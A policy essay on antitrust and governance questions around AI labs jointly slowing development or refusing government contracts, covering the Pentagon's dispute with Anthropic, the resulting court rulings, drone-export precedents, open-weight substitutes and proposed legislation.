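In September 2026, the leading AI companies began arguing publicly about how much they may coordinate, though over the pace of development rather than refused contracts. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He asked the US government to mediate talks between labs, or at least to permit them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

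Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match a commitment Anthropic had made on evaluators. He disagreed about the waiver, saying that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not think it had to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting work. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

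On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that a joint slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They accept that each company may slow down on its own and may ask Congress for regulation or even an exemption, but they object to the companies agreeing among themselves to slow down.

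*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies entirely on press reports and executives' public statements, with no leaked emails or secret meetings. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's reply as the acceptance. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they might be breaking the law, and Altman's decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial. In the days after the filing, no judge had ruled on the claims, and the four companies had not answered the Associated Press's request for comment.

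The case has an obvious weakness, which is that executives who say publicly that the industry should slow down have not necessarily promised to slow down themselves. The plaintiffs may find the weeks of private work between three of the labs more useful, since they could demand documents about it if a judge lets the case go ahead.

Jointly refusing risky contracts would expose labs to different plaintiffs than jointly slowing development would. A slowdown arguably affects every subscriber, but chatbot subscribers lose nothing when a lab turns down a surveillance contract. The natural plaintiff would be the refused buyer. If that buyer is a federal agency, the US government can also sue for triple damages.

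The complaint shows how a plaintiff could use public statements about refusals. If OpenAI had refused the Pentagon's contract in February instead of signing it, a plaintiff could have quoted Altman's remark that he shared Anthropic's red lines as evidence that he had accepted Anthropic's terms.

### Asking for permission

The least drastic way to reduce the legal risk is for the FTC and the Justice Department to publish guidance on what they will tolerate. They did this in 2014 for companies that share warnings about cyberattacks, stating that properly designed sharing was unlikely to violate antitrust law. Congress added a statutory exemption the following year. Guidance on refusals could specify who may run a clearing house and what a notice may contain.

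Labs can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. In 2000 the department sent a favourable letter to an electricity research institute that wanted its industry to exchange information about cyber threats. Reviews can take months, which is far too long for any single contract, but labs would need only one letter for the whole system. The main limitation is that the letter does not bind courts or private plaintiffs, so a favourable one would not have prevented the subscribers from suing.

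The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports competition experts' views on labs that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. One wanted "prompt (!)" replies to requests for letters and opinions, and warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another raised the *Professional Engineers* problem, arguing that the agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to weigh safety against competition, and that if they did so for safety, other social goals would follow. At least one was open to an exemption for explicit coordination. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not name the experts or say how many there were, so their answers are better evidence of what the arguments are than of how widely competition experts hold each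 view.

They may also be more useful to labs that share refusals than to labs that want to slow down together. Several experts thought ordinary analysis of effects could already allow legitimate cooperation, and a notice system restrains competition much less than a common pace of development would. Evan Miller, a competition lawyer, similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

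Officials had not settled on a position. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior American official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them. The EU antitrust chief seems less likely to welcome them. Europe has no equivalent of the waiver Amodei wanted, though the Commission can give companies informal guidance on new questions.

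Only a statute could protect labs from private lawsuits as well as from the agencies, but it would not have to exempt them completely. Since 1984, courts have had to judge registered joint research projects by their effects, and companies that lose pay only single damages. Congress could offer the same terms to a registered clearing house. The Defense Production Act goes further and gives companies a defence for agreements that the government sponsors, as it did for suppliers of medical equipment during the Covid pandemic. That law would fit refusals aimed at the armed forces poorly, since the government would have to sponsor a refusal to supply itself.

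Many politicians and officials suspect that an exemption would shelter collusion. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself, said companies asking for both regulation and an exemption were seeking "barriers to entry" to protect them from challengers. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes companies asking both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

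Labs could misuse an exemption for refusals. They could present a dispute over price as a safety concern and hold out together until the buyer paid more, or quietly divide up customers while discussing which ones were dangerous. They could also declare a new competitor's safeguards inadequate and warn buyers away from it. These risks are greatest if the exemption covers agreements to refuse. An exemption limited to notices and written questions, with an independent operator and records that the FTC could inspect, would give labs far fewer opportunities for abuse.

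A law that banned a dangerous use outright would avoid the problem, because labs could obey it without making agreements with each other. One of the Chamber's experts preferred regulation because the major developers had shown that they would not put safety first by themselves. By November, Amodei was proposing principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

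## When the buyer is the government

An AI lab that turns down its own government is refusing a buyer that also regulates it, can prosecute it, and does business with many of its other customers. By contrast, when Germany refuses to license rifles for a foreign police force, the police can look for another seller but have no power over German law. Labs may also need the government's approval to share refusals safely. In the United States, they would ask the Justice Department for a letter about their plan, and the department's lawyers defended the Pentagon against Anthropic in court.

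The US government has all of these powers and used several against Anthropic in 2026. A city police force or a foreign army has few of them.

### Four kinds of pressure

The mildest response to a refusal is to buy from someone else. Lin (2026), the federal judge who heard Anthropic's case in California, noted in her first order against the government that the Pentagon remained free to move to other developers. Amodei had said the same. But the Pentagon went further and invoked a rarely used security law instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement, as the *Yale Journal on Regulation* blog Notice & Comment points out.

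A government can also write its demands into procurement rules, as Hegseth did in January when he told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. A supplier then has less room to negotiate, because the official it deals with may have no authority to drop the term. The rule let the Pentagon make the same demand of every lab, though OpenAI and Google both attached limits of some kind. The government can do this because it is a single buyer, while labs that agreed on common terms would risk an antitrust lawsuit. A future rule could also forbid suppliers from discussing their negotiations with outsiders, which would stop them from notifying a clearing house.

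A supply-chain-risk designation is a government finding that a supplier endangers national security systems. Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code protects the Pentagon's national security systems. Section 4713 of title 41, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, applies to federal agencies generally. Under section 4713, the head of an agency must find in writing that excluding a supplier is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The agency can then refuse to deal with the supplier and bar contractors from using it in their work for the agency.

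In public, the government went well beyond these laws. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences", according to Techdirt. Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later took a much narrower position in the California court. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they said the section 3252 designation did not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers, or even from using it under a general licence to write software for a military system.

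The government's most coercive option is to force the supplier to do the work. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before other customers' orders. Trump used it in 2020 to make General Motors build ventilators. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei said the Pentagon had threatened to use this law to remove Claude's safeguards. He added that this contradicted its threat to designate Anthropic a security risk, because using the law would treat Claude as essential to national security.

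No court has decided whether the Act reaches that far. Its regulations let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its two limits were such terms. The government could have replied that the regulations were not meant to cover a company's ethical conditions. It would also have had a practical advantage, because the limits were in the contract and could be removed without retraining the model. If such an order were valid, a lab would have to comply no matter how many other labs had refused.

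The Pentagon replaced Anthropic, demanded the clause and designated the company. It had threatened to compel Anthropic, but shut it out instead.

### Judge Lin's ruling

On 27 August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for protected speech, and had denied it the advance notice and hearing that the Fifth Amendment requires. The Daily Journal quotes her as writing that the "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics.

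*The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the judge set aside the section 3252 designation and struck down Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. She set aside the designation partly because section 3252 concerns sabotage and similar threats and does not fit a company that openly insists on contract terms. She called the contractor ban a "secondary boycott", which puts pressure on a company through its customers and partners. That ban reached further beyond the disputed contract than any other part of the government's response. Her order also blocked Trump's government-wide ban, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

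She did not give Anthropic its contract back. MeriTalk notes that the Pentagon could still choose a different AI supplier by lawful means.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Anthropic had to challenge the section 4713 designation separately, because Congress lets only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, review such designations. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for regarding Claude as a risk. He gave three main reasons: Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, these restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested, and the argument over Claude's use in a military operation had left officials unsure whether it would work when they needed it.

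Much of the case depended on two verbs. Section 4713 concerns the risk that "any person" may commit sabotage, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its use, among other effects. Anthropic argued that the list described hostile acts. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains how the majority avoided this conclusion. It took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Neither requires a bad motive. On this reading, a company that trains a model to refuse some requests is manipulating it to deny a use, however good its reasons. (CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case.)

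Anthropic replied that it could not switch off or alter Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". Anthropic's reply therefore did not settle the matter, because a military that wants current technology has to keep accepting updates from someone.

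The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It held that any failure to warn Anthropic before the exclusion was harmless, because the company received notice soon afterward and had a fair chance to contest the decision. It accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused an essential contract term.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets deliberately subversive and deceptive acts and that Congress did not mean it to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

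### How both rulings can stand

The two courts reviewed different measures under different laws. Section 3252 concerns an adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system, while section 4713 concerns anyone who may manipulate a product. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions about section 3252's narrower definition. Her order therefore doesn't require the Pentagon to do anything that the later ruling forbids.

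| Measure | Reviewed by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to all federal agencies | Judge Lin | Blocked |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Judge Lin | Struck down |
| Designation under section 3252 | Judge Lin | Set aside |
| Designation under section 4713 | D.C. Circuit | Upheld; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
| The Pentagon's choice of another supplier | Nobody challenged it | Still allowed |

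The rulings are harder to reconcile on the government's motive. Hegseth relied on both laws in a determination he made on 3 March, after a single dispute with Anthropic. Judge Lin found that he was punishing the company's speech, while the majority in Washington found that he was responding to its refusal of a contract term. He could have had both motives, and the courts were ruling on separate legal actions. But the events were nearly the same, neither court accepted the other's explanation of them, and neither has to follow the other.

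On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. It also complains that it received less procedural protection than courts have given alleged foreign terrorist organisations. Its evidence of retaliation includes Hegseth's public references to Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "ideology".

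The company has some reason for hope. Morse counts three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panels that had sided with the executive. Until the court acts on the request, the section 4713 designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

### Why a rival would hesitate to join a refusal

In the two-lab game, a penalty on refusing can make a lab accept a contract it thinks harmful. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions. If the 10 in the game represents Anthropic's contract, worth up to $200 million, then a $2 billion loss would be 100.

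Suppose a lab faces this penalty only if it refuses while its rival accepts. This is plausible, because a government that needs AI can hardly exclude every good supplier. With h = 12 and no penalty, a lab refuses if it is more than about 71% sure that its rival will too. A penalty of 10, equal to the whole contract, raises this threshold to about 88%, and a penalty of 100 raises it to about 98%. Two labs that both fear the contract would still do better if both refused. But each would need to be almost certain that the other would refuse, and the first to refuse has to act before it can see a notice of refusal from the other.

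If the government punished both labs for refusing, the result would be even worse. A lab that was sure its rival would refuse would then refuse only if it put the harm above 110, compared with 10 without the penalty.

Those figures probably overstate what the next lab would lose. Part of Anthropic's loss came from measures that Judge Lin has now blocked, and the next lab could cite her ruling immediately. However, a supplier can still lose business that the law allows, because its customers don't want to risk crossing the legal limits. After the D.C. Circuit's decision, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The designation requires much less than that.

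The majority's definition also fits other labs. Nearly every developer trains its models to refuse some requests and changes them with each version. OpenAI kept "full discretion" over its safety software, which gives it more control over a working system than Anthropic had over the Claude models on classified networks. If OpenAI used that control to block a use the Pentagon considered lawful, that block would be easier to describe as denying the use of a product than Anthropic's contract terms were, so OpenAI's main safeguard could become the grounds for designating the company.

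A lab can reduce this risk by refusing early. The D.C. Circuit's majority was concerned about the "continued integration" of Claude into systems the Pentagon already used. A company that has never supplied the Pentagon gives it less cause for concern, though military contractors might still be using the company's models.

Labs may also refuse more quietly. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may be more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. If so, competitors would learn less about refusals from the press and have more use for a confidential clearing house. But filing a notice there would be risky for a lab, because it would create a dated record of the kind of refusal that led to Anthropic's exclusion, and government lawyers might be able to demand that record.

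A lab that accepts the Pentagon's contract can still help ensure that the next company to refuse loses only the contract. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Four technology trade associations also filed in support, and OpenAI itself asked the Pentagon to settle. American competition law generally allows companies to petition courts and legislators together, even when it would bar them from agreeing to refuse a customer.

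### The case for leaving limits to elected governments

Opponents of joint refusals can accept that Anthropic was right about the dangers and still object that the decision was not Anthropic's to make, because voters can replace a president but not the board of an AI company. Katsas acknowledged that military AI carries risks in both directions, but wrote that "in our Republic" it is for the president and the secretary of war to balance them (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

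Joel Thayer, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute who supported the government in court, makes a narrower argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier that takes the work and then "reserves control over lawful military uses". A commander who depends on a model needs to know beforehand what it will do.

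The argument is much stronger against suppliers acting together. The Pentagon can replace one lab that refuses, but if the three best labs all refuse, the armed forces have to fight with a worse model because a few executives have judged a legal use too dangerous. The executives may be right this time, but the same power could also be used for bad causes. Labs with different politics could jointly refuse to help a government enforce its tax laws, or deny one party's administration services they had supplied to the other party's.

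Something similar has happened with the drugs used in executions. By the time Pfizer barred the use of its products for lethal injection in 2016, more than 20 American and European drug companies had adopted similar restrictions. Capital punishment remained legal in many states, but officials there struggled to carry it out. Some states bought from small pharmacies and passed laws to keep their suppliers' names secret, and in 2024 Alabama began using nitrogen gas. Supporters of the death penalty could fairly complain that companies had obstructed a policy voters had chosen, though the companies could reply that nobody had voted to make them take part. The refusals also made executions more secretive, which opponents of capital punishment would regret.

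### The case for letting suppliers refuse

A business can normally refuse to sell something to a government, even if the intended use is legal. A law firm can turn down a ministry as a client, and an engineer can leave a weapons project. Even Thayer accepts this, so the disagreement is about the terms on which a supplier may work and how far suppliers may act together.

The law also changes more slowly than the technology, as Amodei argued about purchased data. In their brief for Anthropic, the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) agreed that existing law does not adequately protect Americans from surveillance with AI. They also warned that AI tools could discourage people from speaking freely and make discriminatory profiling easier. If a use is legal only because nobody in Congress foresaw it, a lab that refuses it is not overruling a decision by voters or their representatives.

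The executive branch is also just one part of an elected government. When the Pentagon's lawyers decide what an all-lawful-purposes clause permits on classified work, courts, voters and most of Congress may never see the decision. Even Senator Warren's office could not find out what limits the Pentagon's AI contracts contained. When an official tells a supplier to trust democratic oversight, the people responsible for that oversight often lack the information they need to provide it.

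But secrecy is also an argument against trusting the labs, which negotiate in private too and have investors to satisfy. A refusal helps democratic oversight most when the lab explains it in public, as Anthropic did, so that legislators can decide whether to change the law. It helps least when the lab hides its reasons or has its own stake in the outcome.

On balance, one lab's refusal is compatible with democratic government even if it is mistaken, because other suppliers and the legislature can correct it. A binding agreement among all the leading labs is much harder to justify, because it would let them block a lawful policy for as long as they kept to it, without approval from courts or voters. This objection would be weaker if the labs were refusing something plainly illegal, though they would then have little need for an agreement.

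### Whether consultation meets the objection

A duty to consult leaves each lab free to accept the contract, so the government needs to persuade only one capable lab. Under a binding agreement, it would have to persuade every lab. If lab A refuses a targeting contract, Thayer would still allow lab B to sign it after hearing A's reasons.

Consultation could still end with every lab refusing, which is the outcome the notices are meant to make possible in the assurance game. The refusal would last only while every lab remained convinced, and any lab could end it without breaking a promise, though a critic might still call it a veto. The government could also make its case to the labs. If officials cannot persuade even one supplier that a use is acceptable, even after offering to pay for it, they may have reason to reconsider the use or ask Congress for explicit authority.

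A duty to consult leaves the decision with the lab that is least worried about the contract. This answers the democratic objection, but it also makes the duty a weak protection against undercutting. If the duty had existed in February 2026, OpenAI would have had to ask Anthropic about purchased data, but it could then have signed the same contract.

Two parts of the objection would remain. The first is delay, because five working days is a long time in a war. Labs could let the government certify that a contract is urgent, then accept it at once and consult afterwards. Officials might certify every contract, just as governments sometimes overuse emergency powers, so the clearing house should count the certificates and publish the total. The D.C. Circuit's treatment of urgency is discouraging. Anthropic complained that Hegseth justified skipping advance notice with a single sentence about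 urgent national security, but the majority held that any error was harmless.

The other is that suppliers would be discussing the state's plans without its knowledge. A lab could reduce this problem by telling the agency about the consultation and letting it answer the lab's objection in writing before the lab decided. For classified work, the labs could also ask to send a copy of the refusal and the answer to the congressional committees that oversee the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Committee members can receive secrets that a clearing house cannot, and they can change the law if they think the refusing lab has a valid concern. The Pentagon might object to this too, but it could no longer complain that the labs were keeping the decision from elected officials.

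## What to do about suppliers who do not join

A lab that consults before taking a contract another lab refused may lose the buyer to a supplier that never promised to consult. Arms exporters have competed with such suppliers for decades, and in the market for armed drones this competition eventually weakened a refusal by the United States to sell.

### China and the armed drone

The MTCR's strong presumption against exporting the most capable missiles also covers large drones. For years the United States exported armed versions of its Predator and Reaper drones only to Britain and France, according to an analyst quoted in RUSI's *China Meets Growing Demand for Armed Drones in Middle East* (2019). China had promised to follow the MTCR's rules, but when it asked to join in 2004, the members turned it down, partly because they suspected it of past violations, according to the Lowy Institute.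 As a non-member, China had no duty to consult anyone before selling to a buyer the Americans had refused.

China sold armed drones to Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, all American security partners, according to The Economist's *Predator pricing*. The Emirates bought China's Wing Loong II after the United States refused to sell them armed Predators. By 2018 the state company that makes the CH-4, another Chinese model, had sold more than 30 of them in deals worth over $700 million, Voice of America reported.

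Independent analysts cited in *Chinese armed drones now flying across Mideast battlefields* thought the Chinese drones lagged behind American ones but were good enough for the price, which might be half the American price or less. China also delivered faster and set few political conditions, according to Army Recognition. So the American refusal left these buyers with a worse weapon but more freedom to use it as they liked.

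The United States loosened its drone export policy in 2020 and again in September 2025. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that the State Department decided to review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. The change could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers. An American official told Reuters that it would make the United States "the premier drone provider instead of ceding that space to ...".

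Lost sales were only one reason. The State Department also argued that drones had become common in war and that the controls had to adapt. And Turkey belongs to the MTCR, so some of the competition came from inside the regime. But the official's remark suggests that a refusal gets harder to defend at home with every sale that goes to another supplier. The United States held out longer over Ukraine, which it had not supplied with large drones for fear that the technology would fall into enemy hands. That would have harmed the United States itself, whereas the people most at risk from Saudi Arabia's drones live elsewhere.

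Keeping China out of the MTCR also meant that members could not hold it to the consultation rule. They had reason to hesitate to admit it, since the regime works by consensus and any new member can block decisions. A clearing house for AI refusals could avoid that problem by letting a supplier file and receive notices without a vote on the rules. It could then admit developers whose judgement the other labs distrust.

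### Who could take a refused AI contract

The closest AI equivalent to China's drone makers is a developer that rejects use restrictions. For the Pentagon, that is xAI, which accepted all lawful uses. It is a better substitute than the Chinese drones were, since the Pentagon replaced Claude within about seven months and some users preferred the replacement. The government also intends to keep its alternatives. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a presidential memo in June ordered national security agencies to bring in the most advanced models quickly and "from multiple vendors".

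Open-weight models are harder to deal with because no seller has to agree to each use. The developer publishes the model's trained parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model. A clearing house would not hear about the use, and the developer cannot take the model back. A licence can forbid certain uses, but it is hard to enforce. In 2024, researchers at institutions linked to China's army described a military intelligence tool they had built on Meta's Llama, although Llama's licence barred military use.

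Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months rather than years. If the gap is six months, refusing a buyer today's best model delays them by only about that long, after which they can use a comparable open model without any supplier's permission.

The Pentagon can choose from fewer open models than most buyers. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, note that last year's defence policy act bans certain foreign AI products, such as those of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer of open models. But American companies, including OpenAI and NVIDIA, have also published open-weight models, and the June memo directed agencies to adapt the best open-source technology. A foreign army or a city police force can usually choose any of these models, including DeepSeek's.

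A reseller can supply a model that its developer refused to sell. Developers can require contractors and cloud companies to pass their restrictions on to the final customer, but they may not know who that customer is. Contractors also make it easier to change models. Palantir owns the Maven system and licenses it to the Army, according to Tech Policy Press, so soldiers can keep using the same software while Palantir replaces the model inside it.

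### Uses that do not need the best model

The location-data project, in which a Pentagon office works out where everyone in a city lives, works and worships, hardly needs AI. Ordinary software can find where a phone is at night and on Sunday mornings. A language model becomes useful when the office wants to combine those movements with browsing records and social media posts to write a profile of each person. That mostly takes reading and summarising, which open-weight models do well. The office might also prefer a cheap model because a city of a million people would require a million profiles.

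Fully autonomous weapons may not need a leading model either. A drone that has lost its connection can use only the software it carries, and the largest models will not fit on a drone. A manufacturer could build such a weapon with a small specialised model.

Quality matters much more when the task is choosing targets from a mass of footage and intelligence reports. Suppose the best model wrongly includes four civilian buildings in a list of 200 targets, and an open-weight substitute includes 12. If the buyer goes ahead with the substitute, the refusal has tripled the errors an officer needs to catch. A lab that refuses because its model is unreliable should consider this before it leaves the work to a worse one. The buyer might also drop the project because the substitute is so poor, but a careless buyer is the least likely to do so.

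A refusal is most effective when weaker models cannot do the job. Such jobs may include finding unknown flaws in well-defended software and running a long cyber operation with little supervision. Even then, the refusal works only until another supplier has a model that can do the job.

### Comparing the measures

No measure that labs can take by themselves reaches every substitute.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Does it reach open-weight models? | Main cost |
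|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional commitment | Labs that sign, once enough have signed | No | Serious legal risk |
| Published contract terms | The lab that publishes them | No | The buyer may retaliate |
| Pressure from employees | Labs afraid of losing staff | No | Employees risk their careers |
| Conditions set by investors, insurers, customers or cloud companies | Suppliers and users who depend on them | Only on rented servers | Whoever sets the condition loses business |
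| Law limiting the use | The buyer, whichever model it uses | Yes | Slow to pass |

### Commitments that wait for rivals

A lab could promise to refuse a particular use once certain rivals make the same promise. For example, it might commit not to supply models for analysing purchased data about Americans once Google, OpenAI and xAI have made the same commitment. Until then it could still accept such work, so it would not have to refuse alone.

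It is hard to decide whose signatures an agreement should require before it takes effect. If it requires those of the most important parties, it may never take effect, but if it requires only a certain number of signatures, it may leave those parties out. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, for example, cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and some of them never have. The Arms Trade Treaty needed ratification by any 50 states and took effect in 2014, but without the United States, Russia or China.

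The same trade-off applies to the eight companies that the Pentagon has cleared for classified work. If each company independently has an 80% chance of signing, there is only a 17% chance that all eight sign. There is a 94% chance that at least five sign, but up to three companies could then still take the contract. It would be better to name only the suppliers that the buyer would find hard to replace. For most surveillance work there may be no such suppliers, because an open-weight model would be good enough.

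A buyer can also block a conditional commitment by keeping the last remaining rival from signing. And the lab has admitted that it would do the work if others did, which weakens any claim that the work is wrong in itself. Anthropic's unconditional refusal was more costly but did not have this problem.

Once such a promise is in force, labs would keep it without outside enforcement only in the assurance version of the two-lab game, where each lab prefers to refuse if the other does. The promise may also count as an offer to boycott the buyer under competition law. Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had tried to change the law by adding an exemption for AI. An exemption would help here only if it covered agreements about which customers to refuse.

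### Publishing contract terms

A lab can publish its terms without waiting for other labs. Outsiders can then compare contracts, and a developer with looser terms may have to justify them. OpenAI tightened its surveillance terms within days of publishing them. But the buyer may not allow publication, and it puts little pressure on a company that is content to be known for accepting every lawful use.

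Congress could avoid both problems by requiring the Pentagon to publish the use restrictions in its AI contracts, except for secret details. That would cover every supplier, whether or not it cared about its reputation. The defence policy bill that the House passed in July would create a programme for tracking AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk. The programme would help officials learn from failures, but a surveillance system that works as intended may never count as an incident.

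### Pressure from employees

On 26 February 2026, the day Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, employees of Google and OpenAI were signing an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked the two companies' leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). The Decoder counted about 225 signatures at first, and Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 by 10 March. HRD's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use* reports that more than 100 of Google's AI staff separately asked their chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for the same limits, and that workers at Amazon and Microsoft signed similar letters.

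The letter accused the Pentagon of playing the companies off against each other. *Employees at Google and OpenAI support Anthropic’s Pentagon stand in open letter* quotes it as saying, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." The next day's events counted against this claim, since OpenAI made its deal only hours after Sam Altman had publicly endorsed Anthropic's red lines.

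Google, Amazon and Microsoft had all agreed to classified work by 1 May, so the letters failed in their main aim. They may have helped persuade OpenAI to strengthen its surveillance clause, but customers were also protesting, and outsiders can't tell how much each group mattered. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the contract.

Google's employees had more success against Project Maven in 2018, when only one contract was at stake. By 2026 a company that listened to its staff risked much more. Employee pressure also works only on labs that worry about losing staff. The letter did not address xAI, which had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, and employees cannot withdraw an open-weight model by resigning.

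If Google and OpenAI had agreed to refuse together, as the letter asked, they would also have risked an antitrust case. Employees would be safer asking each company to decide by itself.

### Investors, insurers and customers

AI labs need enormous amounts of money, so investors could in principle require restrictions on use as a condition of funding. But some of the largest investors have their own reasons not to. Amazon and Google both own stakes in Anthropic, and both have agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

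Insurers are unlikely to deter these suppliers by charging them more. They raise prices when they expect to pay claims, and people harmed by military AI will seldom be able to collect from its developer. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from many lawsuits over designs that the government had approved. Courts may not extend that protection fully to AI, but an insurer would still have little reason to worry as much about claims from an airstrike as about claims from a medical chatbot's bad advice.

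Customers have more influence, even over a developer that ignores open letters. A bank could decide on its own not to buy from any developer that supports mass surveillance, though it might have to settle for a model it likes less. A single bank would be unlikely to change a developer's mind about Pentagon contracts, and if several banks agreed to refuse together, they could face a boycott claim of their own.

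Cloud companies can restrict some buyers who use open-weight models. A police department that downloads a model may still rent the servers to run it, and the cloud company's terms can forbid mass surveillance, as Microsoft's terms did when the company cut off Unit 8200. The police could then move to another cloud company or buy their own servers, at some expense. Cloud companies have much less power over the Pentagon, since the June memo calls for new high-security computing facilities.

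### Bills to limit military AI

A law that limits how AI is used binds the buyer, so it applies whether the model comes from Anthropic, xAI or a free download. Several Democrats in Congress proposed such laws after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the clearest of them in March. U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026) would forbid the Pentagon to use AI for three purposes:

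- launching or detonating a nuclear weapon;
- monitoring, tracking, profiling or targeting people in the United States without an "individualized, articulable legal basis", wherever the data came from;
- using lethal force through autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision".

The second ban would stop the location-data project, because the office has no particular reason to track each of the city's residents, and buying the data would not exempt it. The ban would apply less clearly to a search of the same records for one suspected foreign agent. The office might have a legal basis for tracking the suspect, and it is unclear from the text whether scanning everyone else's movements counts as monitoring them.

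The defence secretary could waive the ban on autonomous weapons for up to a year at a time, but only by certifying to Congress that circumstances were extraordinary and that the system erred no more often than trained people doing the same job. The second condition fits Amodei's objection that current models are too unreliable for such weapons. The bill allows no waiver for surveillance. It also ties other uses of AI in autonomous weapons to the Pentagon directive "dated January 25, 2023", so a looser directive would not automatically loosen the law. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the June memo ordered the department to rewrite the directive within 90 days.

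The bill has two large gaps. It covers only the Defense Department, which includes the NSA but not the FBI, immigration officers or local police. It also sets no penalty and gives people the Pentagon monitors no express right to sue, so enforcement would depend mainly on Congress and on officials choosing to obey the law.

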